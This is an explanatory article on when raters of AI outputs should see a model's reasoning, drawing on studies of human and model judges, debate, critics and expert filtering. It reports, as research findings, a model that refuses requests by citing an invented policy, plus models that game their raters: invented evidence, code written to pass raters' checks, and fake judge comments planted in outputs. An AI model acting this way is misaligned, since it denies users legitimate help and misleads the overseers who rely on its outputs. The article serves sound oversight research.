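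DeepSeek's different choices in its two projects make sense because only R1 had an answer key, which made a learned judge an unnecessary risk. The proof-writing model needed a judge that could read the argument, because there was no other useful signal. That verifier gave one score to the whole proof, so supervising reasoning doesn't require a label for every step.

### Matching the feedback to what raters can check

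Which kind of feedback suits a task depends on whether there is a way to tell if the answer is correct and whether raters can check the steps. Raters differ in which steps they can check. A mathematician can check an olympiad proof, and possibly a recent model can too, but most other people cannot. Some tasks have a measurable result although few people could judge the work behind it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, which a program can score on power use and area, whereas rating each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

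| | Raters can check the steps | Raters can't check the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **A key, test or measurement settles the answer** | A competition problem with an answer key. Answer labels can train a model to get answers right, but someone has to read the steps if the reasoning matters. Hiding the reasoning doesn't affect the answer label. | A chip layout with measured power use and area. Outcome feedback is the practical choice, and hiding the reasoning costs little. |
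| **Nothing settles the answer** | A written proof, or a counting problem without a key. Feedback should depend on the argument. Hiding it leaves raters with only their own attempt. | A half-remembered fact without a source, or an argument too long for anyone to follow. Neither kind of feedback is reliable. Hiding the reasoning prevents persuasion but gives raters nothing to judge by. |

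## When hiding the reasoning is still the better choice

The main reason to hide a model's reasoning is that training may make it more persuasive without making the answers more accurate. The clearest evidence that this happens with human raters is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### An experiment in which raters got worse

The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model picked one and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words), too long to read carefully in that time. In the programming task,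 ten students had ten minutes per program and could run each one on their own inputs.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model that imitated people's ratings of answers and arguments on such questions. They trained another with a general reward model based on ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

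| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. The false-alarm rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

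In the first column, raters who had the passage ended up doing worse than chance. Assuming half of the answers were correct, their discrimination fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, and further training on their verdicts would have favoured wrong answers.

The raters had not become careless. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues had also dropped recruits who blindly agreed with the model's arguments, so a less carefully chosen group might have done even worse.

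Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through its argument, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, it gave more correct answers and the false-alarm rate rose much less. Its arguments on the reading task were often so unconvincing that raters marked themselves as unsure. The flawed reward therefore caused most of the persuasion.

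The reading result has two weaknesses as evidence for hiding arguments. First, the paper's list of training data gives only the question and the options as the model's input, not the passage, although the paper also describes arguments that quote the passage. A model that couldn't read the passage would have had little to improve except its arguments. Second, the experiment had no group of raters who saw the chosen option without the argument. With three minutes to find the answer in the passage themselves, such raters might have done little better than guess, although even guessing would have been better than a negative discrimination.

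Hiding explanations would not have prevented the programming result, because the programs came without any. Training taught the model to write wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater typically tried. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before this training was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of those tests, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

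Even when the reasoning is hidden, an answer can mislead raters if it is long enough to be worded in many ways. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects raters best when the answer is a number or a single word.

### Persuasion in later studies

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a shopping assistant, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to satisfy users. Users could see a product's price but had to ask the assistant about its features. When the assistant had no information about a feature, training raised the rate at which it claimed the product had that feature from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers suggested that training had mainly made it stop reporting the facts, rather than confusing it about them.

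These figures measure what the model claimed, not whether anyone believed it. They also show a limit of bare answers, since removing the explanation doesn't make a false "yes, it has that feature" true. If users rate an answer before they learn the truth, a pleasing short answer earns the same reward as a pleasing long one.

Explanations can also raise confidence when the model hasn't been trained against the rater. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), some with a short one (about 24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

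People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with only a statement, and most confident in those with long explanations. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the statement, where chance would be 50%. The data were moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

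Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording between "sure" and "not sure" regardless of how confident the model was, which added misleading information to explanations of every length. But even with ordinary explanations, people ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only about 59 to 60% of the time, while the models' internal probabilities did so 75 to 78% of the time. The explanations left readers without much of the information in those probabilities.

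### A break-even rule

Whether a rise in false alarms matters depends on how common wrong answers are and how much harm they do. Suppose accepting a correct output is worth V and accepting a wrong one costs C, both compared with rejecting it. If p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the average value of a verdict is

p × h × V − (1 − p) × f × C

Let showing the reasoning change the hit rate by Δh and the false-alarm rate by Δf. Showing it pays when

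p × Δh × V > (1 − p) × Δf × C

The left side is the value of the correct outputs that raters now accept, and the right side is the cost of the wrong ones. If both rates rise, showing the reasoning pays only when

V/C > (1 − p)Δf / (p × Δh)

Accuracy treats V and C as equal. Discrimination weights the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equally, which amounts to setting pV equal to (1 − p)C. The same reasoning can therefore raise a rater's accuracy and lower their discrimination.

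The next table applies the rule to results from Palod and colleagues' human study and Tu and colleagues' study of model judges. The changes are per 100 outputs, so they already include the base rate.

| Rater and task | Change in correct outputs accepted | Change in wrong outputs accepted | Showing the reasoning pays if a hit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, engineering-entrance problems | +7.3 | −0.1 | Anything at all |
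| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | +2.6 | +27.6 | More than 10.6 false alarms |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +22.2 | +2.8 | More than 0.13 false alarms |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Natural Questions | −8.0 | −16.2 | Less than 2.0 false alarms |

Taken at face value, the human study favours showing the traces no matter how harmful a wrong answer is. But its estimate of the change in the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true change were one standard error higher, showing the traces would be better only if the benefit of a hit were at least about half the harm of a false alarm. That assumes half of the answers are correct, as in the study. If only one in ten were correct, the benefit of a hit would have to be more than four times the harm of a false alarm.

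When raters saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on Natural Questions, they accepted 2.6 more correct answers per 100 and 27.6 more wrong ones. Showing the traces is therefore worthwhile only if accepting one more correct answer outweighs accepting more than ten wrong ones. This could be true for someone collecting leads, if checking a wrong lead takes a minute and missing a right one wastes an afternoon. It is unlikely to be true for someone who will act on the answers or train a model on the raters' verdicts.

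In the GSM8K row, showing the traces is better only because so few answers were wrong. Claude became stricter when it saw the traces, which reverses the rule. Showing them is better unless the benefit of a correct answer is at least twice the harm of a wrong one.

### Information or just leniency?

The rule compares showing the reasoning with hiding it, but raters could also accept more answers without seeing the reasoning. Accepting a random share t of the answers they would have rejected raises the hit rate h by t(1 − h) and the false-alarm rate f by t(1 − f). If showing the reasoning does no better than this, it has made raters more lenient without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

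When Qwen3-8B saw only the final answers on Natural Questions, it rejected 3.6 correct answers per 100. After reading the reasoning traces, it accepted 2.6 of these, or 72%, but it also accepted 27.6 more wrong answers per 100. Accepting a random 72% of all the answers it had first rejected would have added almost the same number of wrong ones, 27.9 per 100. For this judge, reading the reasoning had about the same overall effect as reversing most of its rejections at random.

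The traces did much more than make the human raters more lenient. Their hit rate rose to 75% while their false-alarm rate stayed at 54%. If they had reached that hit rate by accepting rejected answers at random, their false-alarm rate would have risen to about 71%.

On GSM8K, accepting every answer unread would have gained 22.4 correct answers per 100 and added 3.6 wrong ones, which is close to Qwen3-8B's result with the traces. Someone who only wants to use the answers could therefore skip the judge. If the verdicts are used as rewards, the traces do harm despite the favourable row in the table, because they make the judge worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

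### Why a test before training understates the danger

All these measurements come from reasoning the model wrote before anyone trained it against these raters. Training would change that reasoning, because it favours whatever text raters accept.

Suppose a model writes either plain or polished reasoning for its wrong answers. Raters accept 40% of wrong answers with plain reasoning and 80% of those with polished reasoning, and at first only one in ten has polished reasoning. A test at this point would find that raters accept 44% of wrong answers overall. If raters who see only the answers accept 50% of the wrong ones, showing the reasoning looks safer. But under the update rule from the birthday example, each round of training multiplies the odds of polished reasoning by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

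| Rounds of training | Polished reasoning, share of wrong answers | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 44% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 58% |
| 10 | 86% | 74% |

By the third round, showing the reasoning is worse than hiding it, although neither the raters nor the answers have changed.

The same update rule gives a general result. If a is the chance that raters accept a particular output, then

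rate of change of average a = variance of a

Training raises average acceptance fastest when some of the texts a model can write are much more convincing than others. A one-off test can miss this variation because it measures the average, and a rare but very persuasive style hardly affects that average. When raters see only a number, they give a wrong number the same verdict whatever argument led to it, so training can't favour one argument over another. Training can still move the model towards wrong numbers that look more plausible.

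Seeing the reasoning can make raters' judgments worse because they keep trusting styles of reasoning that used to be reliable. An ideal rater would notice when a style stopped being reliable, so seeing the reasoning would never make their judgments worse.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this kind of change in Qwen3-4B. The model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a key, and learned to prefer the outputs it had accepted to those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two short rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and its discrimination between correct and wrong answers fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

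The new errors also misled judges not used in the training. A Llama judge's false-alarm rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Training against three judges at once, with a reward only when all three agreed, didn't help either. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, however, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

The outputs in this experiment contained a short trace as well as an answer, but Zhou didn't compare judging with and without the trace. The result is therefore better evidence about training against a judge that doesn't check answers than about how much of the harm came from the trace.

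Simply choosing among finished outputs can have a similar effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then picked one per problem based on whether the same model, acting as judge, accepted it. The judge saw only the problem and the code, so there was no separate argument to hide, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. It accepted about 47% of programs picked at random and about 88% of those picked this way, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

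A judge's score in a one-off test is also a poor guide to how well the judge will hold up in training, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. One of their trained models learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy against them and then declare its own refusal appropriate. Strong judges gave these replies high scores.

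### Conditions that favour hiding

With a trusted reference answer, raters can judge the final answer without seeing the reasoning. Using the reference also removes the reward for persuasion. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead of for winning the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about three points.

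Hiding the reasoning also does little harm when raters can solve the problem themselves. Zhou had Qwen3-4B solve each problem without seeing the other model's output and accept only a final answer that matched its own. It solved 93% of the problems this way. It accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.96. When the same judge only scored these answers, its discrimination was 0.06, even though it could catch the errors.

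In a smaller test, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before giving a verdict. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, even though it could still see the other model's output. The improvement came from the judge committing to its own answer, which hiding the output guarantees.

In three short training runs that used the judge's independent solutions as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the trained model's accuracy stayed about the same. The method also needs a capable judge. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

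The same may be true of people who already know the answer, as Palod and colleagues' small sample suggested.

Training a model heavily to win raters' approval can make its errors more convincing, which is a reason to hide the reasoning even when an early test favours showing it. This risk is greatest when the model is often wrong, because there are more errors for training to make convincing. In Zhou's experiments, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy reached 74 percentage points when the model was right about 20% of the time, but only about 9 points when it could reason freely and was right 84% of the time. The case for hiding the reasoning is stronger when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

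### Conditions that favour showing

Showing the reasoning makes the most sense when raters are judging a proof, or can check the steps of a problem they can't solve. It is also safer when their verdicts aren't used for training. A developer who only wants to know how good a finished model is can let raters read its reasoning without rewarding the model for persuading them. The raters still need to be able to use the reasoning, and Qwen3-8B, as a rater, could not do this on factual questions.

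A developer could reward the model based on verdicts from raters who see only its final answers, and have separate raters audit its reasoning. As long as the audit results never influence training, they give the model no incentive to write for the auditors. But if the developer trains many versions and releases the one the auditors like best, this also selects for reasoning that convinces them. With only a few versions to choose from, this pressure is much weaker than in training, where a model may produce millions of outputs.

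If the verdicts must be used in training, the developer should repeat the comparison on outputs from the partly trained model, using problems whose answers are known but withheld from the raters. If the false-alarm rate rises while accuracy stays flat, this suggests that the reasoning has begun to mislead the raters, and the developer should apply the break-even rule again with the new figures.

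## Giving raters evidence they can check instead of an argument

Developers can also show raters something between a full reasoning trace and a bare final answer, such as quotations from outside sources, the results of running a program, a rival's objections, or a clearer layout of the steps. They can change which raters see the reasoning, and when. How safe each option is in training depends largely on who writes the extra material, because training can make a system's own text more persuasive but has no direct effect on a quotation from someone else's web page.

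### Quotations without conclusions

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a fact-checking assistant's output raters should see. Raters recruited online judged single sentences from replies by Google's Gemini chatbot. For each sentence, the assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. A program made sure the quotations matched the search results word for word. The assistant was a separately trained model, so the chatbot did not write the argument for its own sentences.

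The main comparison used 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time. Ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output.

| Shown with the sentence | Raters' accuracy | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
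| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row, though the paper does not state it. One chart caption gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the two figures beside it, so the quotations probably added six points rather than four.

Quotations helped raters when the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. If these rates held for other sentences, the fuller output would beat the quotations only where the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the assistant's verdict alone would be more accurate than either group of raters, so showing them its conclusions would be the best choice only in the narrow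 range between those two figures.

Jain and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of rater, accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and using a majority vote of people for the remaining 15% of sentences. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, and 91.3% when the people also saw quotations. The last figure may be inflated, because people who had practised in earlier rounds could take part.

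The benefit of quotations depended heavily on practice. In a later round, raters without help were 74.1% accurate on the same 280 sentences, and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the assistant's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Every form of help also slowed raters down. Search results without selected quotations took the longest and barely improved accuracy, so much of the benefit came from having the relevant passages selected.

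The assistant's choice of quotations is also the weak point, because an accurate quotation can mislead if the next sentence on the page contradicts it. Nobody had trained this assistant to win raters' approval. If the system under evaluation chose its own quotations, training could favour selective ones, which a program that checks the wording wouldn't detect.

### Running the program

Raters judging code can be given its output on inputs chosen by someone other than its author. In Sorani and colleagues' study, judges made half as many serious mistakes in the code's favour when they had extra files, including run reports.

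The choice of test inputs can matter more than their number. The leap-year program that only checks divisibility by 4 is wrong for three years in every 400. If a bug affects a share b of possible inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − b)ⁿ. A test of 100 random years would therefore miss this bug 47% of the time, while a tester who knows the leap-year rules would find it by trying 1900.

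Someone also needs to know what the output should be. For a sorting program, a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. For other tasks, a slow but simple program can supply correct results for small inputs. Neither method works if the job is to write a clear summary of a log file.

Tests stop being reliable when the system learns what raters usually try, as it did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Developers can choose new test inputs for each rating and hide them from the system. They should include unusual cases, because a program that fails on only three of 400 inputs would otherwise earn almost the full reward.

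### A rival's objections

In a debate, like the one about counting primes, raters see arguments for opposing answers or a critic's objections to a solution. This discourages the system from making claims that its rival can refute.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. Models that could read the story argued for the answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine.

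| The judge receives | People's accuracy | Model judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| An argument from one advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Arguments from two opposing advocates | 88% | 76% |

People's discrimination rose from 0.20 with no argument to 0.56 with one advocate and 0.76 with two.

The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive. For instance, they had them write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges then became less accurate when they read arguments from one advocate, but more accurate when they read arguments from two. This suggests that debate could make the pressure to persuade less harmful in training, although choosing among drafts applies much less pressure than training does.

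Two features of Khan and colleagues' experiment favoured debate. First, the single advocate had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a system would normally defend the answer it considers best. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by having their model defend only its own answers. Second, no group saw genuine quotations without arguments, so the quotations may have produced much of the improvement. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could invent a story that the judge could not refute.

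Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, showing raters two full outputs from their assistant with opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly below the 67.3% of raters without help. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, these raters could search the web, so the debaters had no special access to the evidence. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and the text was twice as long as in any other condition. Whether the assistant's own verdict was right or wrong, raters did about equally well with and without the debate, so many may have ignored the debate. Palod and colleagues' readers did better with arguments on both sides than with bare answers, but that was also a small study.

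### Training with a critic

These experiments tested debate on models that had already been trained, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.

A model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to hard competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right without the answer key. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. In the debate version, the larger model also acted as a critic and wrote a short objection to each solution. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so a higher reward for one meant a lower reward for the other.

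Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The model trained without a critic learned to manipulate the judge directly by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model trained with a critic still took shortcuts but didn't develop these tricks.

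The critic can manipulate the judge too. When the researchers set no word limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time. They therefore limited objections to 50 to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording and rarely conceded that a solution was right, although they had instructed it to confirm correct ones. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason first, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solution's author reply kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate for longer.

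Debate also slowed training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge always saw the written solution, never the final answer alone. A judge that solved two thirds of the problems itself and accepted only answers matching its own would have had a hit rate of about 67%, with few false alarms as long as it didn't repeat the system's mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic makes visible reasoning safer to reward, but it doesn't show that adding a critic works better than hiding the reasoning.

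According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The weakest judges may do better without debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that these judges gained 6.3% on average when two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating it, while stronger judges lost about 3%. Neither method will expose an error that both models make.

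### Making the steps easier to inspect

The layout of a system's reasoning affects how well raters can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, the study with planted errors, Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats. Readers liked best the one in which the system states a plan before carrying it out.

| Format | Faulty step located | False alarms on sound solutions | Chosen as favourite |
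|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

With 50 participants, these percentages correspond to small counts. The first two rows are consistent with readers locating 21 of 22 errors in plain steps and 12 of 21 in planned solutions, a difference of more than three standard errors. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 and 5 of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that readers missed more errors in the planned format, but not that they raised more false objections.

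Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could have found mistakes by comparing versions, while ordinary raters would see only one. Even when the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to locate, the largest group picked the series of smaller questions rather than plain steps.

Plain steps help raters find where an argument fails, but the system still writes the argument. Requiring a step-by-step format during training can also reduce accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues had their model number its steps and keep each one within a set length, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. It may be safer to leave the system's format unrestricted and have a separate model lay out the steps for raters, although that model could remove an error or add one.

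### Taking a verdict before showing the reasoning

Raters can also judge the answer alone, then read the reasoning and judge again. This *staged rating* lets them use the reasoning but keeps a first verdict that it couldn't have influenced. Comparing the two verdicts shows how often the reasoning changes raters' minds, and in which direction. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overrelied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it.

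In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a group that heard from a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

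This result seems weaker than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group started below chance. Random guessing on the second verdict would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages fit 38 correct choices out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. The final 57.6% is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, and slightly more than one standard error above the other group's final accuracy. The debate clearly changed minds, mostly for the better, but it is less certain that the participants could then tell true statements from false ones.

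Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before any debate to 90.4% afterwards, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. A developer who uses a model judge should therefore test that particular judge.

Staged rating protects training only if the developer chooses carefully which verdict sets the reward. Using the second verdict rewards the system for changing raters' minds, whether or not its argument is sound. Using the first avoids this but leaves the reward as noisy as it was with bare answers. One compromise is to base the reward on the first verdict and have an expert review cases where the rater changed their mind. The developer could also send uncertain verdicts to an expert. In Khan and colleagues' debates, dropping verdicts in which people were less than 75% confident raised accuracy to 94% on the 65% of questions that remained.

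Staging takes longer, and some raters will defend their first verdict because they have committed to it. A pilot can test for this by measuring how often raters change their minds when the reasoning contains an obvious correction.

### Saving expert time

Some outputs need an expert who can follow the full reasoning, but few developers can afford one for every output. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study how to filter outputs first. With base rate p, and with h and f as the filter's hit and false-alarm rates, the number of outputs that an expert must read for each correct one found is

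1 + (1 − p)f/(ph)

Suppose one output in ten is correct. Without a filter, the expert reads ten outputs for each correct one. A filter that passes 95% of correct outputs and 31% of wrong ones reduces this to 3.9. If it passes only 15% of wrong ones, the figure is 2.4.

Those rates are close to what Nie and colleagues measured on 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the simpler method, the model judged each whole solution 16 times, and a solution failed if enough of the verdicts were negative. This method rejected 69.2% of unsound solutions while rejecting no more than 5% of sound ones.

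Their own method, OSVerify, rejected 84.7% under the same limit. One prompt makes the model search the solution and its parts for possible errors. Another then has it check each suggested error repeatedly and decide whether it is real and serious. Checking a claim such as "step nine counts five ways, but there are ten" is much easier than judging whether an entire solution is right. The same list could also help experts see where to look.

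The method did even better on a set of Putnam competition problems, but that result is harder to trust. All the correct solutions were official ones and AI models had written all the wrong ones, so a filter could partly succeed by recognising the official style, much as Mahdavi and colleagues' rule about dashes did. On research-level problems, OSVerify rejected 58% of unsound solutions under the 5% limit, so experts would still see the other 42%.

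The researchers chose the cut-off for these tests using the same solutions on which they measured the results. They also tried a more realistic procedure, choosing the cut-off using 100 separate solutions known to be correct. If the cut-off rejects at most one of the 100, we can be about 90% confident that the filter will reject no more than 5% of similar correct solutions. On the Putnam problems, the cut-off chosen this way rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones.

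OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per competition solution, which is a lot of computing but may cost less than an hour of a mathematician's time. In a practical trial with more advanced models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results still held after corrections.

A filter can discard correct outputs without anyone noticing, because experts never see what it rejects. Sending them a small random sample of rejected outputs would show how often this happens. If the filter's verdicts also serve as rewards, the system may learn to write flawed solutions whose errors the filter can't find.

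### A worked choice

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 1,000 hard counting problems that have no answer key. The raters are mathematics students, who can solve 20% of the problems in ten minutes. The model gets 40% right. The costs and success rates here and below are invented.

One of the problems is to find how many regions are formed inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of 20 points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same place inside it. The model answers 524,288. The correct answer is 5,036, but a student who sees only the model's number can do little to check it except try the problem.

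The developer can make this answer easier to check by asking the model for a formula for n points as well as the number. A separate program, written without access to the model's answer, then counts the regions for small values of n.

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions counted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| Model's formula, 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The sixth count proves the formula wrong without anyone having to read an argument. But if the program had stopped at five points, the counts would have made the wrong formula look convincing. The program should therefore test as many points as it can, and the developer should hide the counts from the model.

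For this problem set, small-case counts are a better first choice than the other options. Web quotations are unlikely to help with new problems. A critic would need its own training and careful limits on what it can write. Plain steps might help the students, but the model would still be writing the argument for its own answer.

Suppose the program can count small cases for 70% of the problems, and that the counts expose 90% of the wrong formulas for those problems. The developer can reject those answers automatically, which leaves 622 of the 1,000 for the students. They judge each answer first without the counts and then with them. The second verdict can serve as the reward because the model didn't write the counts.

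| | Bare answers | Small-case counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 400 | 80 | 304 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 600 | 0 | 42 |
| Discrimination | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Student time | 167 hours | 124 hours |

The table assumes that students without counts reject any problem they can't solve, and that students with counts accept every formula that fits them. It allows ten minutes for a bare answer and two more for the second verdict. The developer also has to pay for the counting programs, which add 175 hours at 15 minutes for each of 700 problems, so the first round costs more than rating bare answers. The programs can be reused in every later round of training, while the students have to rate each new output.

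The 42 wrong answers come from formulas that fit every small case and fail later. They are worrying because training would make the model more likely to produce such formulas. The developer should have experts read the full reasoning behind a random tenth of the accepted outputs, about 35 per round. If the estimates are right, about four of those would be wrong. The developer should use these audits to decide how to change the counting programs, but never as part of the reward.

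Before committing to this plan, the developer can run a pilot on 400 similar problems that have known answers and are new to both the students and the model. The pilot should use 200 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. The wrong answers should be the model's own, because planted errors may be easier to find. Two groups of students give staged verdicts, one with the counts and the other with the model's reasoning traces. The second group's first verdicts also measure how well students do with bare answers. After automatic rejection, the two groups would have about 674 outputs to rate in total, which would take about 135 hours at 12 minutes each, or longer if the traces are long.

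To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between the two groups' discrimination, each group needs at most about

n ≈ 7.8/Δ²

verdicts on correct answers and as many on wrong ones. With 200 of each, the pilot can detect a difference of 0.2. A difference of 0.1 would take about 800 of each. The formula treats the verdicts as independent, so new problems are worth more than extra verdicts on the same ones.

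The pilot should last for several sessions, because Jain and colleagues' quotations stopped helping once raters had practised. The developer should also fix the decision rule before seeing the results. It would be reasonable to adopt the counts if they raise discrimination by at least 0.2 over bare answers and the traces don't do clearly better. Whether it chooses the counts or the traces, the developer should test them again on a partly trained model before using them for rewards. If more wrong formulas fit every small case in that test, the developer should extend the counts or send more of the accepted answers to experts.
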